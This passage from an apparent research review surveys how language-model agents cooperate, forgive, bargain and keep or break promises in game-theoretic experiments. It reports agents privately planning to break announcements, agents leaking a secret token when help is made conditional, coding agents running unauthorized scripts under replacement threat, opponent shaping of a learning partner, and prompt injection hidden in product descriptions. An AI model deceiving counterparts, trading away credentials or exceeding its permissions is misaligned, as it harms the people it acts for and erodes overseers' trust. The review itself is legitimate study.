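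With no information about the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%. Each model had only ten such trials, but passive compliance is unlikely to produce a rate as low as 20%. It doesn't fit the results from small groups either. Jung and colleagues had five copies of a model play one another in ten-round matches, without knowing which copy they faced. In some groups, they told two of the copies to keep cooperating and forgive occasional defections. This raised the other copies' cooperation by about 9 points in the reasoning models and lowered it by about 10 in the instruction-tuned models, which may have taken advantage of forgiving partners.

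### How larger models respond to a defection

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five larger models what they would do in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked each question 50 times, called the moves L and R, and didn't let the models explain their answers. The answers give a complete rule for a player that remembers only the previous round, which is enough to calculate how that player would do against any partner.

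The last two columns of the table are such calculations. The first gives the model's points against ALLD at δ = 0.9. Another ALLD would earn 10 points in that match, so any shortfall from 10 is the model's loss from false trust. The last column covers two copies of the model that have been cooperating until one defects by accident.

| Model | Closest rule | Total against ALLD, δ = 0.9 | Rounds until both copies cooperate again |
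|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GRIM | 9.0 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pavlov, with some randomness | 6.7 | 9 or 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | 5.2 | About 4 |
| GPT-5 | Between Pavlov and Forgiver | About 4.7 | About 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | 4.7 | Not until another accident |

GPT-4o loses the least to a defector but never returns to cooperation after an accidental defection. Llama and GPT-5 recover quickly but lose about half their points to a defector. Claude's rule, Forgiver, defects once after a betrayal and then cooperates again regardless of what the other player did. This works when players take turns, but when they move at the same time, two Forgivers respond to an accidental defection by exploiting each other in alternate rounds, and they average 2.5 points a round.

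A selfish partner can also exploit Forgiver by always defecting. The partner then earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which matches steady cooperation in an endless game and beats it if the game might stop. Claude's rules nevertheless won 12 of 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran among the five models' strategies. The models in these tournaments nearly always opened with cooperation, so the results are weak evidence of how Forgiver would do among exploiters.

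Claude's forgiveness also depended on how much history the prompt contained. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had betrayed it in the round before that. With only one round described, Claude may have seemed forgiving partly because it didn't know about the earlier betrayal.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in whole games, with the full history visible to them. Cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma mostly lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated after each kind of move by their partner.

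| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes Opus as close to tit-for-tat (TFT) with moderate forgiveness, and the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges. In a ten-round game, the difference is small. A model that forgives 4.5% of defections takes about 22 rounds on average to break out of mutual defection with a TFT partner, so it will usually behave like GRIM until the game ends. The forgiveness rates also include games against ALLD, where refusing to forgive is correct, so they aren't false-alarm rates.

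GPT-5 Nano made the opposite mistake from a trusting model. It cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, including the first, so it had little chance to find out which partners would reciprocate.

Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6, but the two models faced different partners. Nine frontier models played only fixed programs, once per pairing, while the other 16 also played one another. A cooperative model will have a lower cooperation rate when more of its partners defect, so the partners may explain part of the difference.

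Models that behave similarly in earlier rounds can differ in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than half the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. An agent that played both would learn little from the first nine rounds about what to expect in the tenth.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

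In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and never again. Changing the labels, the order of the options, the cover story or the currency made little difference.

GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge against a partner that had started cooperating, but it also earned GPT-4 more points. In each round, a player got 10 points for defecting against a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. GPT-4 earned 90 points in total, whereas it would have earned 72 by returning to cooperation in round 2. Its partner got 10 points instead of 82. Because the partner kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, the game can't show whether GPT-4 was refusing to forgive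 its partner or exploiting it.

GPT-4 did not exploit a partner that cooperated in every round. It also cooperated in every round and scored 80 points, although defecting would have scored 100. But when Akata and colleagues accurately told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it became less cooperative and defected in all ten rounds.

GPT-4 resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. This addition lowered GPT-4's own score but raised the joint score. Including it would be sensible for a purchasing agent whose suppliers sometimes send the wrong pallet, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest supplier to pass off cheating as a mistake.

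### The forgiving models of earlier experiments

Earlier results showed more cooperation. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against partners that defected at random at various rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are, and rarely retaliated when the partner defected less than 30% of the time. But Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated.

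Forgiving a partner that moves at random has no benefit. With the usual payoffs, a model playing a partner that defects 30% of the time averages 2.1 points a round if it always cooperates and 3.8 if it always defects. Llama 3 played best of the three models by that standard. The experiment shows how much defection the models tolerated, but not whether they could restore cooperation with a partner that responds to their moves.

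Most of the newer models retaliate much more consistently. In Pal and colleagues' baseline test, Llama 3.3 was the only one of the five models whose rule sometimes cooperated straight after a betrayal, in 13 of 50 trials. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 established strategies, where they performed about as well as the best of them. The models retaliated when provoked, but they were slow to defect first, and they forgave. When a partner changed strategy during a game, they responded within a few rounds.

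Newer models don't consistently move toward either error, however. GPT-4 was already unforgiving in Akata and colleagues' experiments. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. When a firm replaces its agent's model with the next version, the agent may therefore treat the firm's trading partners very differently.

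### Cooperation with a correlated stranger

Some models cooperate more readily with a copy of themselves. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied this in seven frontier models as part of an analysis of more than 200,000 decisions. They found that the models responded to how likely the other agent was to choose as they did. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

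Under the usual payoffs, correlation between the agents' moves could matter even in a single round. Suppose the other agent makes the same move as the model with probability *q*. The model can expect 3*q* points if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) if it defects, so cooperation has the higher expected score when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation treats the model's choice as evidence about the other agent's. Someone who counts only what the choice causes would still defect, because the model's move doesn't change what the other agent does.

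A hostile agent can exploit such reasoning by claiming to think like its victim and then defecting. Whether the claim works will depend on which model the victim runs on. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which calls its method the first framework for testing how models respond to signals that another agent is similar to them, found drastic differences between models.

Cuhel and colleagues also found marked differences between models in how they forgave and exploited partners over repeated rounds. They could predict some of a model's behaviour after observing it in 5 to 10 scenarios. The predictions explained about half of the variation in held-out scenarios on average, and 70% at best. This could help a firm choose a model, but predictions about any particular deal could still be quite wrong.

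### Steering another model into a bad deal

A language model agent can also change how its partner plays, if the partner is learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on repeated games of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner saw only the last pair of moves and adjusted its parameters after each game to raise its own score. A shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and adjusted its parameters only after a series of five games, so its training rewarded moves that changed how the partner would play later.

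The table shows average points per round after training. The payoffs differ from the usual ones. For the third row, the researchers gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, bonus for cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
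| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the partner learned to cooperate almost all the time with the shaper, which almost always defected, even though the partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest. Partners that started out more cooperative tended to end up with slightly less. Giving an ordinary learner a longer summary of the game didn't have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage didn't come just from having more information.

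The same method raised the partner's score when it was used to encourage cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a smaller reward. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, but when one player was a shaper, both learned to hunt the stag.

These results show that steering is possible, but the conditions favoured it. The partner was a small model retrained only on its games with the shaper. A purchasing agent whose parameters stay fixed during a contract can't be steered this way. It could become vulnerable if a firm later trains it on its own trading records, which a supplier could shape over many months.

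### Why the models defect

A model may defect because it misjudges its partner. The model in the previous section, for example, identified TFT correctly and then rejected that answer after further reasoning. But wrong beliefs can't explain why GPT-4 defected more when it knew what its partner would do. Akata and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and cooperation in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. GPT-4 could predict from the fifth round that its partner was alternating, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option. It began to alternate when they asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing. In games with 195 people, GPT-4 prompted this way achieved slightly more mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the people's scores there didn't improve.

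Qwen's calculation suggests a narrower error in its beliefs about its partner. It estimated how likely the partner was to cooperate but ignored how the partner would respond. The long-run reminder helped, which suggests that a short horizon was part of the problem. However, this evidence comes from one model, and the reminder's wording also implies that defecting is the wrong answer. Comparing it with a reminder that mentions the total score without that implication would help separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of the hint.

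Short horizons explain the larger models' behavior less well. GPT-5 defected only in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, and Gemini 3 Pro also changed its behavior most sharply at the end. Both patterns require some attention to how many rounds remain. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept the same rules when the stated chance of the game ending after each round rose from 1% to 50%, apparently cooperating without considering the horizon. Written reasoning alone doesn't explain defection either, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in single rounds with or without it.

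The wording of the prompt has a larger and better-documented effect. Pal and colleagues' original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting, but GPT-5 and Llama did not. The payoffs had not changed, and constant defection is a poor way to maximise points in a long game with a partner that reciprocates. The three models seem to have treated the sentence as an instruction to be selfish in each round. When the prompt asked them to maximise points while keeping the other's welfare in mind, all five models behaved roughly like Forgiver, or even more generously.

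Jung et al. and Tewolde et al. both told their models to maximise their own points, so some of the defection they measured may be a response to that instruction. It can't be the only cause, since GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in Akata et al.'s games, which didn't include that instruction.

Other details of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' baseline test and cooperated in every round with copies of itself in Georgousis and colleagues' games, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games but often defected against copies of itself in Georgousis and colleagues' experiment. The studies differed in labels, payoffs, game length and whether the models could reason first, so it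 isn't clear which difference was responsible. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had models write complete strategies in advance and found that the prompt's format affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" shifted different models' behavior in opposite directions.

A firm can estimate how the wording of its agent's instructions affects the agent's score. Suppose an agent told to maximise points plays ALLD, and one whose instructions mention the other side's welfare plays Forgiver. At δ = 0.9 and with the usual payoffs, Forgiver scores 16 points more than ALLD against TFT and about 5.3 fewer against ALLD. Forgiver is the better choice if at least one stranger in four plays TFT and the rest always defect. If a cheated player loses 15 points instead of scoring zero, Forgiver's shortfall against ALLD grows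 to about 84 points, and at least 84% of strangers have to play TFT for Forgiver to be the better choice.

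## Negotiation and judging a counterpart by what it says

Most of the models in the previous section could only cooperate or defect. Two purchasing agents arranging a real deal also haggle over terms, describe their costs and promise what they will ship. These messages give each agent more evidence about its counterpart, but they also give the counterpart more ways to mislead it.

A hard bargainer demands a large share of the gains but delivers what it agreed to, while a deceiver makes false claims or breaks its promises. An agent can easily confuse the two because both may open with harsh terms and give way slowly. The worst a hard bargainer can do is walk away, but a deceiver can leave the agent worse off than if it had made no deal. For example, an agent that pays $80 for parts and receives worthless ones loses the $80.

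### What concessions reveal about a reservation price

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price it will accept, and a buyer's is the highest it will pay. Each side normally keeps this price secret. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) puts language models in this position. In each round, a buyer and a seller each submit a price and a free-form message, and they trade at the midpoint once the bid is at least as high as the ask. If the rounds run out, both get nothing. Only the prices commit the agents, so an ask of $84 shows that the seller would accept $84, provided it intends to deliver, while a message saying "I can't go below $80" shows very little about its reservation price.

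Suppose a supplier asks for $100, then $90, then $84. Its concessions were $10 and $6. If it gives up the same fraction of the remaining distance to its reservation price each time, the agent can work out where the asks are heading:

reservation price = 84 − 6²/(10 − 6) = 75.

The formula gives an estimate for any three asks with shrinking concessions, so the first check on it is the fourth ask, which should be $80.40 if the pattern holds. If the supplier is saving its largest concessions for a deadline, the estimate of $75 will be too high.

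The supplier can also fake the whole sequence. Suppose the parts are worth $85 to the buyer, and the buyer tries to split the gains equally by offering a price halfway between $85 and its estimate of the supplier's cost.

| Supplier | Price | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is $75 | $80 | $5 | $5 |
| Cost is $60, and the buyer knows it | $72.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Cost is $60, but the supplier imitates a cost of $75 | $80 | $5 | $20 |

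The imitation gains the supplier $7.50. But if the parts were worth only $70 to the buyer, the two sides would fail to agree, and the supplier would lose the $5 it could have earned at a price of $65.

In a one-off deal, the buyer can test the supplier by offering $72.50 and refusing to go higher. A supplier with a cost of $60 should accept, because it has no later deal to protect. A supplier with a cost of $75 has to refuse, and the buyer loses the $5 it would have gained. The test is worthwhile if the chance of a fake is above 40%.

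The same test can fail when the two firms expect to deal every month. At δ = 0.9, a supplier with a cost of $60 that accepts $72.50 reveals its cost and can expect $12.50 in each of ten months, or $125. If it refuses and the buyer concludes that its cost is $75, it gets nothing this month but can expect $20 in each of nine later months, or $180. A patient supplier will therefore refuse whether its cost is $60 or $75, so the buyer learns nothing from the refusal. The low-cost supplier imitates a high-cost one much as a hostile counterpart imitates good conduct until it gains more by stopping, though here the buyer still gains $5 a month from the deal.

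### Inferring preferences from bids

Most contracts cover more than price, and an agent can gain by finding out which terms matter most to the other side. One simple method in automated negotiation assumes that negotiators concede first on the terms that matter least to them. Suppose a supplier makes these four offers.

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 30 days | 6 months |
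| 2 | $100 | 30 days | 12 months |
| 3 | $95 | 30 days | 18 months |
| 4 | $90 | 30 days | 24 months |

The agent first gives each term a weight of one third. It adds 0.1 to a term's weight each time that term stays the same from one offer to the next, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Delivery stayed the same three times, price once and warranty never, so the weights become 45%, 31% and 24%. The agent might then accept slow delivery in return for a lower price.

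A Bayesian negotiator instead lists sets of preferences its counterpart might have and updates their probabilities after each bid, much as an agent does with types. To do this, it must assume how a counterpart with given preferences would bid. The usual assumption is that the counterpart starts with the offer that suits it best and gradually concedes.

A counterpart can exploit either method. A supplier that could easily deliver in ten days may insist on thirty so that the buyer will pay for faster delivery. Its offers contain no false statements, and a supplier that really can't deliver sooner would make the same offers.

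Language models may be bad at inferring a counterpart's position from its offers, and their own offers may reveal little about theirs. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators. The people adapted smoothly and inferred the other side's position and strategy. The models tended to start at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible and aim for fixed points, whatever their bargaining power. If the buyer fits a concession curve to such a model's offers, it may learn more about the model's habits than about the firm's costs.

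### Which models drive a hard bargain

A Yale University analysis used 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to examine which one wins and why. Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

Other experiments suggest that firm negotiators gain more in one-off deals, even though they lose some of them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller. It completed 91.7% of its negotiations, the lowest rate of any seller, but captured 72.6% of the gains when it reached a deal. Multiplying the two gives about 67% of the available gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer and captured only 24.3%. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found the same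 pattern in games with 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the others often rejected, but they still gained the most.

More capable models don't always bargain harder. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o mini earned an average of $2,782 as a buyer and GPT-5.2 earned $2,059, even after allowing for GPT-4o mini's failed and irrational deals. GPT-5.2 left more of the gains to the seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found that general-purpose models selling to several buyers with hidden budgets tended to make concessions when they should have looked for a buyer willing to pay more. It attributes this to training that rewards politeness and cooperation.

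Friendliness is weak evidence of good intentions, because a firm that plans to cheat can write a warm prompt as easily as an honest firm can. Friendliness can also be a tactic. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from competition entrants, and MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes.

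### Private plans, public announcements and actions

To tell whether a model meant to break its word, an experimenter needs to know what it planned before it spoke. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded these plans in five-player games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would say. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn. Making an announcement did not reduce an agent's payoff, and agents did not have to keep their word. After reading all the announcements, each agent chose its action. The agents then saw what everyone had done and gave one another trust scores from 1 to 5, which they could consult in the next round.

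The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Each group played each game twenty times, with ten rounds each time. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where all five used the same model. Figures in brackets give the share of those breaks where the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
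|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: splitting the bill equally rewards expensive orders | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons: a shared lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: everyone loses unless someone volunteers | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
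| Public goods: agents pay into a shared pool that grows by half | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link: rewards depend on the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Averaged over all eighteen combinations, agents broke 49% of their announcements and had planned about four fifths of those breaks. No model was honest in every game or dishonest in every game. GPT-5.2 planned almost all its breaks in the diner's dilemma but very few in the volunteer's dilemma, where it mostly switched its choice after receiving the other agents' announcements.

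The study's design probably raised these rates. The prompt told the agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which encourages them to consider lying. In the three games with numerical choices, even a difference as small as announcing 5 and playing 4 counted as a broken announcement. Shi and colleagues also caution that a model's written plan may not reflect how it reached its decision.

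The first round was close to a one-off encounter, because the prompt didn't mention any later rounds. Agents broke 70% of their announcements in that round and 44% in the tenth. The change varied widely. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke 100% of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and somewhat more after that, while GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round.

In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer. No agent did in any of the twenty games for either model, so every agent lost 5 points. An agent that believes someone else will volunteer gains by staying out, so these promises may have helped cause the failure.

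### What broken announcements did to other models

In mixed groups, the clearest losses came in the diner's dilemma, which works like a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. An agent that switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 points and lowers each other agent's score by 1.2.

A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. These scores are consistent with the other agents always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. When a single GPT-5.2 agent announced last among four Llama agents, it averaged 6.31 and they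 averaged 1.82, compared with 2.99 when all five were Llama.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as talk. The all-Llama groups make this doubtful, because their agents announced the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated despite their announcements. Llama may just cooperate more in this game, whatever the other agents announce. Running the game without the announcement stage would show which explanation is right.

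The losses also depended on the mix of models. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, Llama scored higher, 4.38 points to 1.53, a reversal that neither explanation predicts. A large gap in scores doesn't always mean one side harmed the other. In the El Farol game, one Claude agent earned 8.5 points more than each of the four Llama agents, mainly because the Llama agents stayed home, which always scores 0.

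The agents' trust scores tracked honesty more closely than cooperation. Llama agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5 in the diner's dilemma, although nearly all of them cooperated. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 once the agents began truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. A purchasing agent that scored suppliers this way would trust a firm that openly said it was sending defective parts more than one that threatened to send defective parts but sent good ones.

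### When an announcement should change a belief

A promise is evidence of cooperation only if cooperative counterparts make it more often than hostile ones. If every supplier promises sound parts, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent should ignore it.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. In a single round of the usual prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk should carry no information. A speaker that plans to cooperate gets 3 more points if the listener cooperates than if it defects, and a speaker that plans to defect gets 4 more, so both have a reason to promise cooperation. A promise can carry information if there is a penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is more than 2 points, even a selfish speaker that has promised to cooperate will do so.

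Announcements are more believable when the speaker would gain nothing by lying. In the weakest-link game, an agent that plans to make no effort scores 0 whatever the others do, so a false promise of high effort gains it nothing. Claude kept every promise in that game. The other two models broke some of theirs, although the share they broke had fallen to about one in ten by the tenth round.

A speaker that often breaks its promises can still be informative. If a supplier always did the opposite of what it announced, the agent could predict it perfectly. The rates of broken promises that Shi and colleagues report therefore don't measure how much a listener could learn. To measure that, we would need to know how often each model made the same announcement before different actions.

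Repeated dealings let the agent compare a supplier's words with its deliveries. Suppose again that cooperative firms send bad batches 10% of the time and hostile firms 90%. Suppose also that cooperative firms warn the buyer of 80% of their bad batches, and hostile firms warn of 10% of theirs.

| Bad batch | Likelihood ratio | Effect on even odds |
|---|---|---|
| No information about warnings | 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 | 10% chance of cooperative |
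| With a warning | 0.08/0.09 ≈ 0.89 | 47% |
| Without a warning | 0.02/0.81 ≈ 0.025 | 2.4% |

If a firm warns the agent about a bad batch, the batch is only weak evidence that the firm is hostile, because a cheat usually prefers to hide defects. But if the agent forgives every batch that comes with a warning, hostile firms will start sending warnings too, and warnings will no longer help the agent tell them from cooperative firms. The agent can prevent this by accepting a warning only if the firm also replaces the parts or cuts the price.

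### Help in exchange for a secret

A hostile agent can also use talk to get something the other agent should never trade. The AI Alignment Foundation tested this in November 2026 with a secret token, a credential that works like a password. In results the foundation calls preliminary, agents posted the token in 2% of 43 ordinary trials and in 15% of 181 trials in which other agents made their help conditional.

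The first figure amounts to a single leak, so the normal rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 12%. The increase is still unlikely to be chance. If agents also leaked the token 15% of the time in ordinary trials, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing at most one leak in 43 trials. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told that they would be replaced if they failed. The study used cheap coding models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

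Conditional help is hard to judge because both hostile and cooperative agents offer it. A tit-for-tat player, for example, keeps helping only those who help it in return. A request for a secret should make an agent suspicious, since a helper rarely needs another firm's password. An agent that never trades such secrets doesn't have to decide whether the counterpart asking for one is hostile.

Repeated contact makes even a modest leak rate dangerous. If each request has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten requests have about an 80% chance of obtaining the token. Retaliating next month can't undo a leak the way it can make up for a bad batch. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month of social life among thousands of language model agents and found that privacy violations increased when the agents moved from single exchanges to longer social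 ones.

### Losses in agent marketplaces

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling employees' belongings, each with $100 to spend. Stronger models got better deals, and the people who lost out didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. This weakens the usual advantage of repeated dealings, because people who don't know their agent did badly have no reason to change it or avoid the same counterpart.

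A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices. Each agent had a short chat with its owner to learn their tastes, and its ranking of books then agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners. When Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times, an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did. A firm with a weaker model may therefore be unable to make up the difference by instructing it to bargain harder.

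Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings*, studied retail negotiations in which agents acted for both shoppers and merchants. Buyers with weaker agents paid on average about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. An agent's own mistakes could cost the buyer far more. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally sold for about $1,000, although the buyer's budget was $500.

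These losses were due to a counterpart's skill or to carelessness, and they are weak evidence of how much a dishonest seller could take. The people in Project Deal were volunteers from one company, with little reason to cheat each other. Anthropic itself warns that firms would have different incentives, and that agents acting for real customers would face attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A seller could put such instructions in a product description, so a purchasing agent might be manipulated before the first offer.
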